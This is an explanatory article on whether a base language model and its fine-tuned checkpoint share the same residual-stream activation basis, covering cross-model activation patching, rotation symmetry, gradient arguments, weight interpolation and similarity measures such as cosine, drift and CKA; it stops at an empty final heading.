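# Whether a Base Language Model and Its Fine-Tuned Version Share the Same Activation Space

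## What does it mean for two checkpoints to share an activation basis?

A language model computes, from a stretch of text, how likely each possible next word is. Developers first pretrain a base model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as dialogues or arithmetic problems. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, from some point in this process. To learn what fine-tuning did to a model, researchers often run the base and fine-tuned checkpoints on the same text, copy some of the intermediate results (the activations) from one into the other, and see what happens to the output. This works only if a given pattern of activations means the same thing in both models.

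### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. A stack of layers, usually several dozen, then revises these vectors. Each layer computes an internal state for every position, which can draw on earlier positions but not later ones. The answer comes from the state at the last position after the final layer (Laubrock, 2026, *Represented but misread*).

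Each layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information from one position to another, and its feed-forward block (the MLP) works on each position separately. Both parts add to the existing vector and leave the old contents in the sum. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, write one layer as

$$z'_l = z_{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(z_{l-1})), \qquad z_l = z'_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(z'_l)),$$

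where $z_l$ is the state after layer $l$ and Norm is a rescaling step. The vector at any depth is therefore a running total of the original token embedding and everything the layers below have added to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this total the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel: a head "reads" by projecting the stream onto some directions and "writes" by adding a vector back in. The stream can have tens of thousands of dimensions in a large model, while a single head often works with 64 or 128. A later head picks up what an earlier head wrote only if it looks along the same directions.

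The activation basis is the assignment of meanings to directions that all the weights depend on. The architecture does not determine it. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, gives a model with exactly the same behaviour. Training produces one of these equivalent arrangements, and there is no reason to expect two separate training runs to produce the same one.

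Fine-tuning starts from weights that already have such an arrangement. In full fine-tuning, the developer trains all of them. In low-rank adaptation, the subject of *LoRA* (2021), the developer freezes each pretrained matrix $W_0$ and trains only a correction $BA$, so the new matrix is $W_0 + BA$, where $B$ is $d \times r$, $A$ is $r \times k$, and $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with $r = 16$, that means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Either way, the fine-tuned model has the same layers, heads and stream width as its base model, so a vector copied from one to the other will run without error, whether or not it is meaningful there.

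### Activation patching inside one model

Researchers first copied activations within single models. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the method as three runs. In the first, the model processes a "clean" prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores its activations. In the second, the model processes a "corrupted" prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher records the output. In the third, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the stored one from the clean run. If the model now answers "Paris", that component matters for the answer. Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring the effect by the difference between the model's raw scores (logits) for "Paris" and "Rome", scaled so that 0 matches the corrupted run and 1 matches the clean run.

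What a patch reveals depends on how the two prompts differ. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the running example "The Colosseum is in". Patching from an Italian version of the sentence finds where the model tracks the language, and patching from "The Louvre is in" finds where it handles the landmark. The direction of copying also matters. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether they are sufficient to restore a behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run (noising) tests whether the clean activations they replace are necessary for it. The two tests can give different results when an output requires both A and B, because corrupting A is enough to break the output but restoring A alone doesn't recover it.

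When a stored activation vector replaces another within the same model, each direction means the same thing in both vectors because the same weights produced them. The later layers therefore receive the same kind of information along the same directions.

### Copying between checkpoints: the entity-tracking study

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, kept the prompt constant and varied the model, a procedure they named cross-model activation patching. They wanted to explain why training on arithmetic had made a model better at a seemingly unrelated task, tracking which object is in which box. In a typical prompt, the apple is in box F, the computer is in box Q and so on for seven boxes, and the last words are "Box F contains the". Guessing among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time. The base model, Llama-7B, got 66% right,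 and Vicuna-7B, a version fine-tuned on user conversations, got 67%. Goat-7B, a version fine-tuned on arithmetic with LoRA, and FLoat-7B, which Prakash and colleagues trained on the same data without LoRA, both got 82%.

Llama-7B finds the right object in the prompt and outputs its name using a circuit of 72 attention heads, which fall into four groups. "Structure Reader" heads collect information about each segment of the prompt. "Position Detector" heads locate the right object in the prompt, "Position Transmitter" heads carry that location to the last token, and "Value Fetcher" heads use it to look up the object and pass its name to the output. When every other head in the arithmetic-tuned models was replaced with its average output, the same 72 heads still reached 72 to 73% accuracy, while random sets of 72 heads got almost nothing right.

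A separate search in Goat-7B gave a larger circuit of 175 heads. Prakash and colleagues describe it as roughly a superset of the original, which slightly overstates the overlap, since only 54 of the 72 original heads reappear in the same role. Still, the groups of heads had the same roles in all the models, so comparing the circuits didn't show which step had improved. The patching experiment addressed that question, including for Goat-7B.

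1. Give Goat-7B a box prompt and store the outputs of one group of heads from its circuit, for instance the 56 heads that carry out the Value Fetcher role.
2. Give Llama-7B the identical prompt.
3. When Llama-7B reaches those same heads, at the same layers and positions, discard their outputs and put Goat-7B's in their place.
4. Let the rest of Llama-7B finish the computation with its own weights, and check whether it names the right object.
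5. Repeat over many prompts, then for the other groups, and then with FLoat-7B as the donor.

Patching the Value Fetcher heads raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. Patching the Position Transmitter heads also raised it substantially. Prakash and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had strengthened an existing mechanism by improving its information about position and enriching its representation of the object.

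The Value Fetcher result is the larger of the two but probably the less demanding test of whether the models share a basis. These heads are near the end of the chain and act directly on the output. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that, in ordinary patching, a component copied from a late layer already reflects all the upstream computation in the donor run. The 56 outputs already more or less contain Goat-7B's answer, so Llama-7B only has to decode the name of an object. Patching the Position Transmitter heads requires more of Llama-7B, because its own Value Fetcher heads must use a location encoded by Goat-7B to attend to the right word. They could hardly do this if Goat-7B encoded locations in directions that Llama-7B doesn't use.

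A patch might also raise accuracy partly by displacing a harmful activation, so the gain is not a pure measure of the information transferred. When Prakash and colleagues silenced every head in Llama-7B outside Goat-7B's circuit, again by substituting average outputs, accuracy rose from 66% to 77% even though they imported no activations. They suspect that some heads in the base model work against the correct answer.

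The method assumes that the base model can use the activations it receives. Prakash and colleagues note that the fine-tuned models could have used entirely different subspaces, or vectors of a different size, and they take the patch's success as evidence that they did not. That inference is reasonable, but a failed patch is harder to interpret, because the donor's activations may have contained nothing useful or the recipient may have been unable to use them. The study covered one task and three fine-tuned versions of one base model, and its conclusion leaves open whether the result is typical.

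Later work has made the assumption more routine. Sun and colleagues, who use the same fixed-prompt design to study instruction following, assume that the residual stream gives a common coordinate system for their analysis. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) copy a different object, the stored keys and values through which earlier tokens influence later ones, in both directions between a model and its LoRA fine-tune. Across three models and twelve tasks, conventions such as always answering in German mostly transferred to the unmodified model with the cache, while capabilities such as extracting records in JSON format mostly did not.

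The failure to transfer a capability would be ambiguous on its own, as described above, but the other results help explain it. The unmodified model evidently can read the fine-tuned model's cache, since it picks up the German. In the reverse direction, the fine-tuned models kept much of their trained capability while working from the unmodified model's cache of the prompt. The more likely explanation, which Loos and Eberle give, is that these capabilities depend on the fine-tuned weights when the model writes the answer.

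### A change of coordinates and a change of content

Suppose two branches of a shop each keep a stock book with one row per product and two columns, the number of tins and then the shelf number. If one branch swaps its columns, a row that read "4, 12" becomes "12, 4". It still means four tins on shelf 12, but copied into the other branch's book it would mean twelve tins on shelf 4. Swapping the columns back corrects every row. Now suppose the columns are in the same order, but the second branch has recounted and found only three tins. The rows differ again, but no general rule converts one book into the other, and an auditor would want to know about the difference.

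The swapped columns correspond to a coordinate change between two checkpoints and the recount to a content change. In symbols, let $h_{\text{base}}(x)$ be the base model's vector for an input $x$ and $h_{\text{ft}}(x)$ the fine-tuned model's vector at the same layer and position. A pure coordinate change has the form

$$h_{\text{ft}}(x) = R\,h_{\text{base}}(x)$$

with one rotation $R$ for all inputs. Say that a later layer of the base model reads the stream with a matrix $W$. The corresponding layer of the fine-tuned model then has $WR^{\top}$, and since $WR^{\top}R\,h_{\text{base}} = W h_{\text{base}}$, nobody could tell the two models apart from their outputs. Copy the fine-tuned vector into the base model, however, and the later layer computes $WR\,h_{\text{base}}$, which for a large rotation bears no useful relation to what it needs. The patch has damaged the base model and revealed nothing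 about fine-tuning.

A pure content change has the form

$$h_{\text{ft}}(x) = h_{\text{base}}(x) + \delta(x),$$

where $\delta(x)$ depends on the input. Here the later layer receives what it would have received anyway plus $W\delta(x)$, and the effect of that extra term is what a patch is meant to detect. Real pairs of checkpoints may well combine the two. Patching is informative to the extent that $R$ is close to doing nothing.

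A fixed correction can remove something the model has learned as well as a change of coordinates. For example, fine-tuning could teach the model to favour German by adding the same vector to its activations for every input, and subtracting that vector would remove the effect. Agreement after a fixed correction is therefore good evidence of a coordinate change only when the correction preserves the information in the activations, which a rotation does but subtracting a constant may not.

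Severe coordinate changes do occur, at least between models with no common ancestor. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine copies of Pythia-70m that differed in their random starting weights. McCann took a sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of feature directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them, from one copy and applied it to the others. At most layers, it reconstructed their activations less accurately than always predicting the average would have. After applying a single rotation per pair of models, fitted on one batch of text, the reconstruction captured between 85 and 99% of the variance. The rotations were about as far from the identity (no change) as random rotations would be, with a Frobenius distance of 31.99 compared with the 32.00 expected by chance.

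The copies were still not perfect rotations of each other. After the correction, the activations of individual dictionary features had average correlations across models of only 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer.

McCann also compared two checkpoints from one copy's training run, at steps 3,000 and 143,000. The dictionary from one checkpoint failed on the other in the same way, and a rotation repaired most of the damage. These checkpoints are separated by far more training than ordinary fine-tuning involves, so the result is weak evidence of how much fine-tuning rotates a model's activations. It does show that checkpoints with a common origin don't necessarily share coordinates.

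### Close vectors, working readers, usable states

"Sharing an activation space" can mean several things, and two checkpoints may share one in some senses but not others.

The similarity of the two models' vectors for the same token is the easiest thing to measure, but the furthest from what patching requires. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) compares the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B with its mathematics version. When the analysis matched each coordinate of one model's stream with its best counterpart in the other's, about 96% of coordinates were paired with their original partner. The values in the matched coordinates nonetheless had a median absolute correlation of only 0.30, so low similarity need not mean that the basis has been scrambled. Even when similarity is high, patching can fail, because a small difference can lie along a direction to which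 later layers are very sensitive.

Another test is whether a tool fitted to one model's activations still works on the other's. One such tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that recovers one property from the activation vector. Laubrock trained probes on each checkpoint, tested them on the other, and measured how much sensitivity they lost compared with probes trained and tested on the same model. Laubrock first standardised each checkpoint's activations with that checkpoint's own averages and spreads, so the test concerns the direction that separates the classes and would miss a uniform shift of the whole stream. A probe also depends on very few directions, so it can keep working while thousands of others change their meaning.

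Patching has a stricter requirement, that one model's later layers can use the other's state. A working probe does not show this, because even a model's own activations can contain information that has no influence on its answers. In Laubrock's tests with negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", probes could tell true from false almost perfectly in every model, including the base models, yet several base models answered as if the information were missing.

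Testing for use means running the hybrid, and then one has to separate the effect of the imported information from the shock of crossing between models. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) has a neat control for this. The lower layers of one checkpoint act as a "writer" and the upper layers of another as a "reader", and the material is pairs of matched arithmetic problems that differ in whether a digit carries over. The effect of the carry is

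$$\Delta_{\text{carry}} = m(h_{\text{opposite carry}}) - m(h_{\text{same input}}),$$

where $m$ is the reader's preference for the digit that the opposite carry would produce. Both terms involve a transfer between checkpoints, so whatever disruption the transfer itself causes should largely cancel. A positive difference means that the reader understood the carry. The experiment was exploratory and rested on 15 pairs of problems, but the control would suit almost any study of this kind.

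Laubrock's patching experiments offer a second safeguard. They measure how much of the behavioural difference between two checkpoints a patch carries over, from 0% (the recipient behaves as before) to 100% (it behaves like the donor). The result can fall outside that range, which means that the patched model behaves in a way that neither checkpoint does. Fine-tuning alone does not explain such a result, because part of it comes from combining the two checkpoints.

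## Why would fine-tuning leave the activation basis in place?

*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for making models smaller, gives in full the short proof of Elhage and colleagues' remark about rotating the whole residual stream. This rotational symmetry also explains why fine-tuning, unlike a fresh training run, is unlikely to change the basis.

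### The rotation symmetry

Let $Q$ be an orthogonal matrix, meaning that $Q^{\top}Q = I$. Multiplying by $Q$ rotates or reflects all vectors together and preserves their lengths. To rotate a model's stream by $Q$, one changes the weights in four places:

- each token's embedding $e$ becomes $Qe$;
- each matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ that reads from the stream becomes $W_{\text{in}}Q^{\top}$;
- each matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ that writes to the stream becomes $QW_{\text{out}}$;
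- the matrix $W_{\text{head}}$ that turns the final state into word scores becomes $W_{\text{head}}Q^{\top}$.

Now follow one token upwards. It enters as $Qx$ instead of $x$. Before a layer reads the vector, RMS normalisation divides it by its typical size,

$$N(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\|x\|^2/d + \varepsilon}},$$

where $d$ is the width of the stream and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Rotation doesn't change $\|x\|$, so $N(Qx) = Q\,N(x)$. The reading matrix then cancels the rotation, because $W_{\text{in}}Q^{\top}Q\,N(x) = W_{\text{in}}N(x)$. The attention heads or the MLP receive exactly the numbers they received before and compute the same result, and the new writing matrix puts that result into the rotated basis. If the original layer added $F(x)$, the stream now holds $Qx + QF(x) = Q(x + F(x))$, the original state after that layer, rotated. The same thing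 happens at every layer, and at the top $W_{\text{head}}Q^{\top}$ undoes the rotation for good.

In two dimensions, a head that reads the first coordinate of the vector $(3, 4)$ gets 3. Rotating the vector a quarter turn counterclockwise gives $(-4, 3)$. A head rotated the same way reads the second coordinate and still gets 3, while the original head would get $-4$.

Most models also multiply each coordinate of the normalised vector by a learned gain. These gains stretch some axes more than others, so they don't commute with a rotation. But the next matrix can absorb them. If $\gamma$ is the list of gains, the proof still works with $W_{\text{in}}\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)$ in place of $W_{\text{in}}$. LayerNorm, an older scheme, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Output-Aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (Thrash, Chen and Kolouri, 2026) explains that this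 subtraction treats the direction $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$ differently from all others. Ashkboos and colleagues fold this subtraction into the neighbouring matrices as well.

A stream of 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million independent angles of rotation. The architecture fixes none of them, so separately trained models need not share a basis. McCann's Pythia copies did not share one. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) compared two transformers that did not share one either, and the rotation that best matched their weights had angles spread almost evenly around the circle.

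### The gradient argument

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and so from one particular choice of $Q$. To change the basis, training would have to move the weights along the family of rotated models. Write $\theta$ for all the weights together and $\theta(t)$ for the weights after rotating the stream by an angle $t$ in some plane. Every model in this family gives the same outputs, so the loss $L$ (the error that training reduces) is the same for all of them. Differentiating $L(\theta(t)) = L(\theta)$ at $t = 0$ gives

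$$\langle \nabla L(\theta),\, s \rangle = 0, \qquad s = \left.\frac{d\theta(t)}{dt}\right|_{t=0}.$$

The gradient is perpendicular to $s$, the direction in which the weights move when the stream starts to rotate. Plain gradient descent steps along $-\nabla L$, so to first order no step rotates the basis. Similarly, a ball placed on the side of a perfectly level trough rolls down the side but not along the trough's length.

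*Neural Mechanics* (2020) has an early version of this result, describing the gradient as "always perpendicular" to such directions. Zhao, Walters and colleagues proved it for general continuous groups of symmetries in *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* (2022). The result doesn't depend on the training data, because rotated models give the same output for every input. The gradient therefore has no rotational component on the fine-tuning set or on any random batch drawn from it, so the noise from sampling batches doesn't push the weights towards rotation either. The same holds for reinforcement learning, provided that the objective depends on the weights only through the model's outputs.

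Zhao and colleagues also showed that, under this condition, the "angular momenta" of the two weight matrices in a simple two-layer network with rotation symmetry sum to zero in every plane. If one matrix turns clockwise, the other must turn anticlockwise. The same derivation applies to all the matrices attached to a residual stream. A change of basis needs them all to turn the same way, which the condition forbids at any given moment.

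### How a rotation can still build up

A path through weight space can end in a rotated position even if no step along it includes a rotation, because the path curves. Geometers call this holonomy. Similarly, a car can't move directly sideways, but a driver can shift it sideways into a parking space through a series of permitted moves. *Random Dot Product Graphs as Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes holonomy for matrices $X$ and $XQ$ that represent the same graph. In two or more dimensions, a path that starts at $X$ and never rotates at any point can return to the same graph at $XQ$ instead of $X$. This applies to training because gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) also never rotates at any point along its path, as *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) proves for small networks.

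Conserved quantities fixed at the start of training do not always rule this out. In *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) give the example of a small network that multiplies its input by two 2-by-2 matrices in turn. The network has four independent families of equivalent weights, but gradient flow conserves only three independent quantities, and the rotation family has no conserved quantity of its own. The effect should still be slight for a short path, because the net rotation around a small loop grows with the area it encloses, roughly as the square of the loop's length.

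Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, is a more direct problem. It divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones. As a result, the step is no longer perpendicular to the symmetry direction. Suppose a model had only two weights, the rotation direction was $s = (1, 2)$ and the gradient was $(2, -1)$. The gradient is perpendicular to $s$, because their inner product is $2 - 2 = 0$. Adam's first step depends almost entirely on the signs of the gradient's components, so it goes along $(-1, 1)$. The inner product of that step with $s$ is $-1 + 2 = 1$, so the step moves partly along the family of rotated models.

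The argument is also weaker because training takes steps of finite size. Nguyen and Montúfar trained a language model by ordinary stochastic gradient descent and tracked quantities in its attention layers that gradient flow would conserve exactly. These quantities stayed roughly constant while the model learned, but for some groups of weights they drifted during long runs.

McCann's comparison of an early and a late checkpoint from one Pythia run suggests that such effects do add up over pretraining. The gradient argument is a reason to expect little rotation from fine-tuning, but estimating how little requires looking at how far the weights move.

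### How much the weights would have to change

Rotate every plane of the stream by the same angle $t$. Each vector then moves along a circle, and the straight-line distance between its old and new positions is $2\sin(t/2)$ times its length. The rows of a reading matrix and the columns of a writing matrix are vectors in the stream, so for each such matrix

$$\frac{\|WQ^{\top} - W\|_F}{\|W\|_F} = 2\sin(t/2),$$

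where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. (For a writing matrix, replace $WQ^{\top}$ with $QW$.)

| Rotation in every plane | Relative change in each matrix |
|---|---|
| 1° | 1.7% |
| 10° | 17% |
| 45° | 77% |
| 90° | 141% |

A random rotation also requires a relative change of about 141%. This agrees with McCann's Frobenius distance of 32, since Pythia-70m's residual stream has 512 dimensions and $32/\sqrt{512} \approx 1.41$.

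Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu et al., 2024) found that supervised fine-tuning typically changed individual weights by no more than 0.002. In a matrix 4,096 wide, a weight's size is commonly around $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$. Even if every weight moved by the full 0.002, the relative change would be about 13%, enough to rotate the whole residual stream by about 7 degrees if the change did nothing else. Most weights move less than that, and the changes also have to encode what the model learned.

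The settings of a training run give a similar estimate. In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-11B with a learning rate of one millionth and began reinforcement learning from checkpoint 1,100. If that number counts training steps and the optimiser was Adam, which normally moves a weight by at most about the learning rate per step, no weight could have moved by much more than 0.0011. That is about 7% of 0.016 and enough for a rotation of 4 degrees. To reach that limit, every weight would have to move in the same direction at every step. If the directions were random from step to step, the change would be closer to 0.2%. The limit rises in proportion to the learning rate and the number of steps, so increasing either would allow a larger rotation.

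LoRA is even more restrictive. Rotating a plane changes two dimensions of the stream, so a rank-16 correction to a full-rank 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can rotate at most 8 of the stream's 2,048 planes. If the developer also freezes the embeddings, as is common with LoRA, the vectors that enter the stream can't rotate at all.

This calculation rules out a large rotation of the whole stream, but not of a small part of it. If a matrix's weights are spread evenly across the planes, turning 31 of the 2,048 planes by 90 degrees changes the matrix no more than turning all of them by 10 degrees. A patch that depended on one of those 31 planes would fail, even though the average similarity between the two checkpoints would stay high.

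### Interpolating between checkpoints

Averaging the weights of two models provides a rough experimental check. For models with weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, one evaluates the loss at $\lambda\theta_A + (1-\lambda)\theta_B$ for values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The models have linear mode connectivity if the loss at each $\lambda$ is no higher than the same weighted average of the two models' losses. Any excess is called a loss barrier.

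Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, measured barriers between pairs of separately trained Pythia models. The barriers ranged from 4.60 to 9.89, depending on model size. At 4.60, the mixed model gives the correct next token about a hundredth of the probability that the originals give it. Li and Shen then rotated the residual streams to align them, matched up the attention heads and MLP neurons, and aligned the coordinates inside each head. These steps reduced the barriers to between 0.18 and 0.86 without changing what either original model computed.

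Not all of that improvement comes from the stream. Theus and colleagues isolated the stream's contribution better in two small GPT-2-style models. The barrier between the models was 4.35 without alignment. It fell to 1.58 when they matched the heads and neurons and aligned the streams only by reordering coordinates, and to 0.41 when they allowed rotations of the stream. A mismatched activation basis therefore accounts for a substantial part of the barrier between separately trained models.

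In *What Is Being Transferred in Transfer Learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) found a barrier between image classifiers trained from random starts, but none between those fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. Li and Shen similarly describe separately trained language models as much harder to merge than fine-tuned ones.

Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, tested the activations as well as the loss. They fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model on different tasks and found that, at each layer,

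$$h_l(\lambda\theta_A + (1-\lambda)\theta_B;\, x) \approx \lambda\, h_l(\theta_A; x) + (1-\lambda)\, h_l(\theta_B; x),$$

where $h_l(\theta; x)$ is the activation at layer $l$ for input $x$. This property, cross-task linearity, is what one would expect if the models store their information in the same directions, so that averaging the weights averages the activations too.

These results are consistent with a shared basis, but weight interpolation is insensitive to moderate rotations. Suppose that model B is model A with every plane of its stream rotated by $t$, and that the two models' weights are averaged. Each vector in the stream then points halfway between its two versions, and so does each row that reads it. The rows and vectors still line up, but every reading shrinks by a factor of $\cos(t/2)$. For a rotation of 10 degrees, that is a loss of 0.4%, which would hardly affect the output.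 However, an activation copied straight from B into A would differ from A's own activation by 17% of its length. Interpolation could therefore succeed despite a rotation large enough to disturb patching, so its success is good evidence only against the large, arbitrary rotations that separate unrelated models.

### Rotated singular vectors

Jin and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that fine-tuning is mainly a rotation. They trained Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-7B to make the number 24 from four playing cards, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in a harder test. Llama's accuracy on this test peaked at 17.5% early in supervised training, fell to 9.0% by its end, and recovered to 15.4% after reinforcement learning.

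To find out what had changed, Jin and colleagues split the weight matrices by singular value decomposition, $W = U\Sigma V^{\top}$. For a matrix that reads from the stream, the columns of $V$ are directions in the stream, the columns of $U$ are directions inside the layer, and the singular values in $\Sigma$ are how strongly the matrix connects each pair. The singular values they examined changed by no more than about 0.005. The singular vectors seemed to turn by 25 to 30 degrees for the strongest ones in the first layer's MLP and by close to 90 degrees for the weakest.

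Even a small change in the weights can produce angles this large, because singular vectors can turn a long way when their singular values are nearly equal. Suppose a matrix has 1 and 1.001 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Replacing the zeros with 0.001 changes the matrix by 0.1% and its singular values by less than 0.001, but turns its singular vectors by 32 degrees. Large matrices have thousands of closely spaced singular values, so we should expect large angles even after light fine-tuning.

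The angles are harder to interpret because their published definition compares the spaces spanned by all the singular vectors on one side of the matrix. If every angle between those spaces were at least 25 degrees, the matrix would have to change by at least $\sin 25° \approx 42\%$, several times what the learning rate seems to allow. So the plotted angles probably compare individual vectors or smaller groups of them.

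Jin and colleagues also offer a theory of why an optimiser would prefer to rotate. If one matrix $W_1$ feeds directly into another, $W_2$, a rotation $R$ between them cancels:

$$(W_2R^{\top})(RW_1) = W_2W_1.$$

They argue that training drifts along such rotations because these leave the loss unchanged and require little change in the weights. But the gradient is zero along directions in which the loss is constant, so gradient descent does not move along them. The claim that rotations require less weight change is also an algebraic error, since a small change $\eta$ in the singular values produces a squared weight change on the order of $\eta^2$, the same as a small rotation.

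An attention head's output matrix can cancel a rotation of its value matrix, because nothing nonlinear comes between the two. The rotation then doesn't change what the head adds to the residual stream, but it would affect a method such as Loos and Eberle's, which copies the values from inside the heads. In an MLP, a nonlinear function separates the two matrices. Theus and colleagues show that for GELU, a common choice of function, only a reordering of the neurons cancels.

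The stream-side singular vectors can turn without the shared basis changing. If a layer's $V$ turns, that layer reads a different mixture of directions, so it computes something different. The basis changes only if the embeddings, the output matrix and every other layer turn by the same $Q$. The angles for separate matrices can't show whether that has happened.

Jin and colleagues' restoration experiments are more informative. They put the base model's singular vectors back into the fine-tuned model while keeping the fine-tuned singular values. Those values had hardly changed, so the resulting matrices were very close to the base model's. Doing this in only the first quarter of the layers recovered 70 to 80% of the performance on the harder card game. The remaining fine-tuned layers could evidently use a stream written largely by base-model weights, which would be very unlikely if fine-tuning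 had rotated the whole stream by a large angle.

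## How is the similarity of two residual streams measured, and what does each measure miss?

To compare two checkpoints, a researcher runs both on the same text and records the residual stream at one layer. For token $i$, call the base model's vector $x_i$ and the fine-tuned model's vector $y_i$. Stacking each model's $n$ vectors as rows gives two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, with one column for each of the stream's $d$ coordinates. The usual measures reduce these matrices to a single number, which can discard much of the information in them. For example, suppose the stream has two coordinates and the text has one true statement and one false one.

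| Last token of | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| the true statement | (10, 1) | (10, −1) |
| the false statement | (10, −1) | (10, 1) |

A later layer of the base model reads the second coordinate, and the model outputs "true" if it is positive. Patching in the fine-tuned vectors reverses the base model's output both times.

Fine-tuning may have reversed the sign convention and changed the later layers to match, which would be a coordinate change, or it may have taught the model to call true statements false, which would be a content change. A useful measure should detect the flip in either case.

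### Cosine similarity and relative drift

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors:

$$\cos(x_i, y_i) = \frac{x_i \cdot y_i}{\|x_i\|\,\|y_i\|}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Researchers usually average it over tokens. In the example, it is $(100 - 1)/101 = 0.98$ for both tokens. The score is high because the first coordinate, which is 10 everywhere and carries no information about truth, outweighs the second.

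Mean-centred cosine subtracts each model's average vector before computing the cosine. Both averages are (10, 0), which leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1) for the base model and (0, −1) and (0, 1) for the fine-tuned one. Corresponding vectors now point in opposite directions, so the centred cosine is −1, which reveals the flip.

Real activations also have a large shared mean. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes a cloud of activations that is far from the origin relative to its size, so the shared mean would dominate every similarity unless the activations were centred by subtracting it. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), the average cosine between the centres of different clusters of activations in Pythia-160m was 0.362 before centring and 0.002 after. Without centring, dissimilar activations within a single model can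 therefore have a cosine well above zero.

Centring each model's activations on their own mean also removes any constant vector that fine-tuning has added, such as one that favours German. Subtracting the base model's mean from both sets of activations removes the offset that the models share but keeps any shift between them.

Both versions of cosine ignore length. Relative drift includes it:

$$r = \frac{\|Y - X\|_F}{\|X\|_F}.$$

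This is the typical distance that the vectors have moved, as a fraction of their typical original length. For a single token, Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, splits it exactly into a change of length and a change of direction. If $\rho = \|y\|/\|x\|$ and $c$ is the cosine between the two vectors, then

$$\frac{\|y - x\|^2}{\|x\|^2} = (\rho - 1)^2 + 2\rho(1 - c).$$

When the lengths are equal, only the second term remains, so a cosine of 0.98 corresponds to a drift of 20%, and a cosine of 0.90 to a drift of 45%. The same difference looks smaller when reported as a high cosine than as drift.

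A large mean also makes relative drift look small, because it enlarges the denominator. In the example, each vector moves by 2 and has a length of about 10, so the drift is 20%. Let $X_c$ be the centred base activations, which are $X$ with the average row subtracted from each row. Dividing by their size instead, $\|Y - X\|_F / \|X_c\|_F$, gives a drift of 200%.

### Linear CKA

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, wanted to compare networks trained from different random starting weights, whose coordinates don't correspond. They proposed centred kernel alignment, which in its linear form is

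$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y_c^{\top}X_c\|_F^2}{\|X_c^{\top}X_c\|_F\,\|Y_c^{\top}Y_c\|_F}.$$

CKA can also be described as the cosine between two tables, one for each model, with each table treated as one long list of numbers. A model's table contains the inner product of every pair of its centred token vectors, so it shows how the model arranges the tokens relative to one another. Rotating or reflecting all of a model's vectors, or adding the same vector to all of them, leaves its table unchanged. Scaling them all equally multiplies every entry by the same amount, which doesn't change the cosine.

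In the two-token example, the inner product in both models is 1 between each token and itself and −1 between the two tokens, so the tables of inner products are identical and CKA is 1.

Kornblith and colleagues deliberately made CKA insensitive to rotation, but not to every invertible linear map. A measure that ignores all such maps gives the same score to any two full-rank representations once the network is at least as wide as the number of examples. Their choice makes sense for separately trained networks, but patching requires the directions themselves to match. In Wu's experiments, CKA and drift ranked two training methods in opposite orders. Wu treats CKA as an auxiliary statistic because rotating or rescaling a vector changes the result of multiplying it by a fixed output matrix.

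A high CKA does not rule out a rotation between two checkpoints' activation spaces. Laubrock used a high CKA to support joining the layers of two checkpoints without an adapter, but also checked the perplexity of the joined models, which is better evidence because a rotation would have raised it.

CKA is unaffected by rotation, so it is more useful alongside a measure that is sensitive to it. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) pairs CKA with centred cosine for this reason. If training only rotated the stream, the cosine would fall while CKA stayed near 1.

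### Principal angles and the Procrustes error

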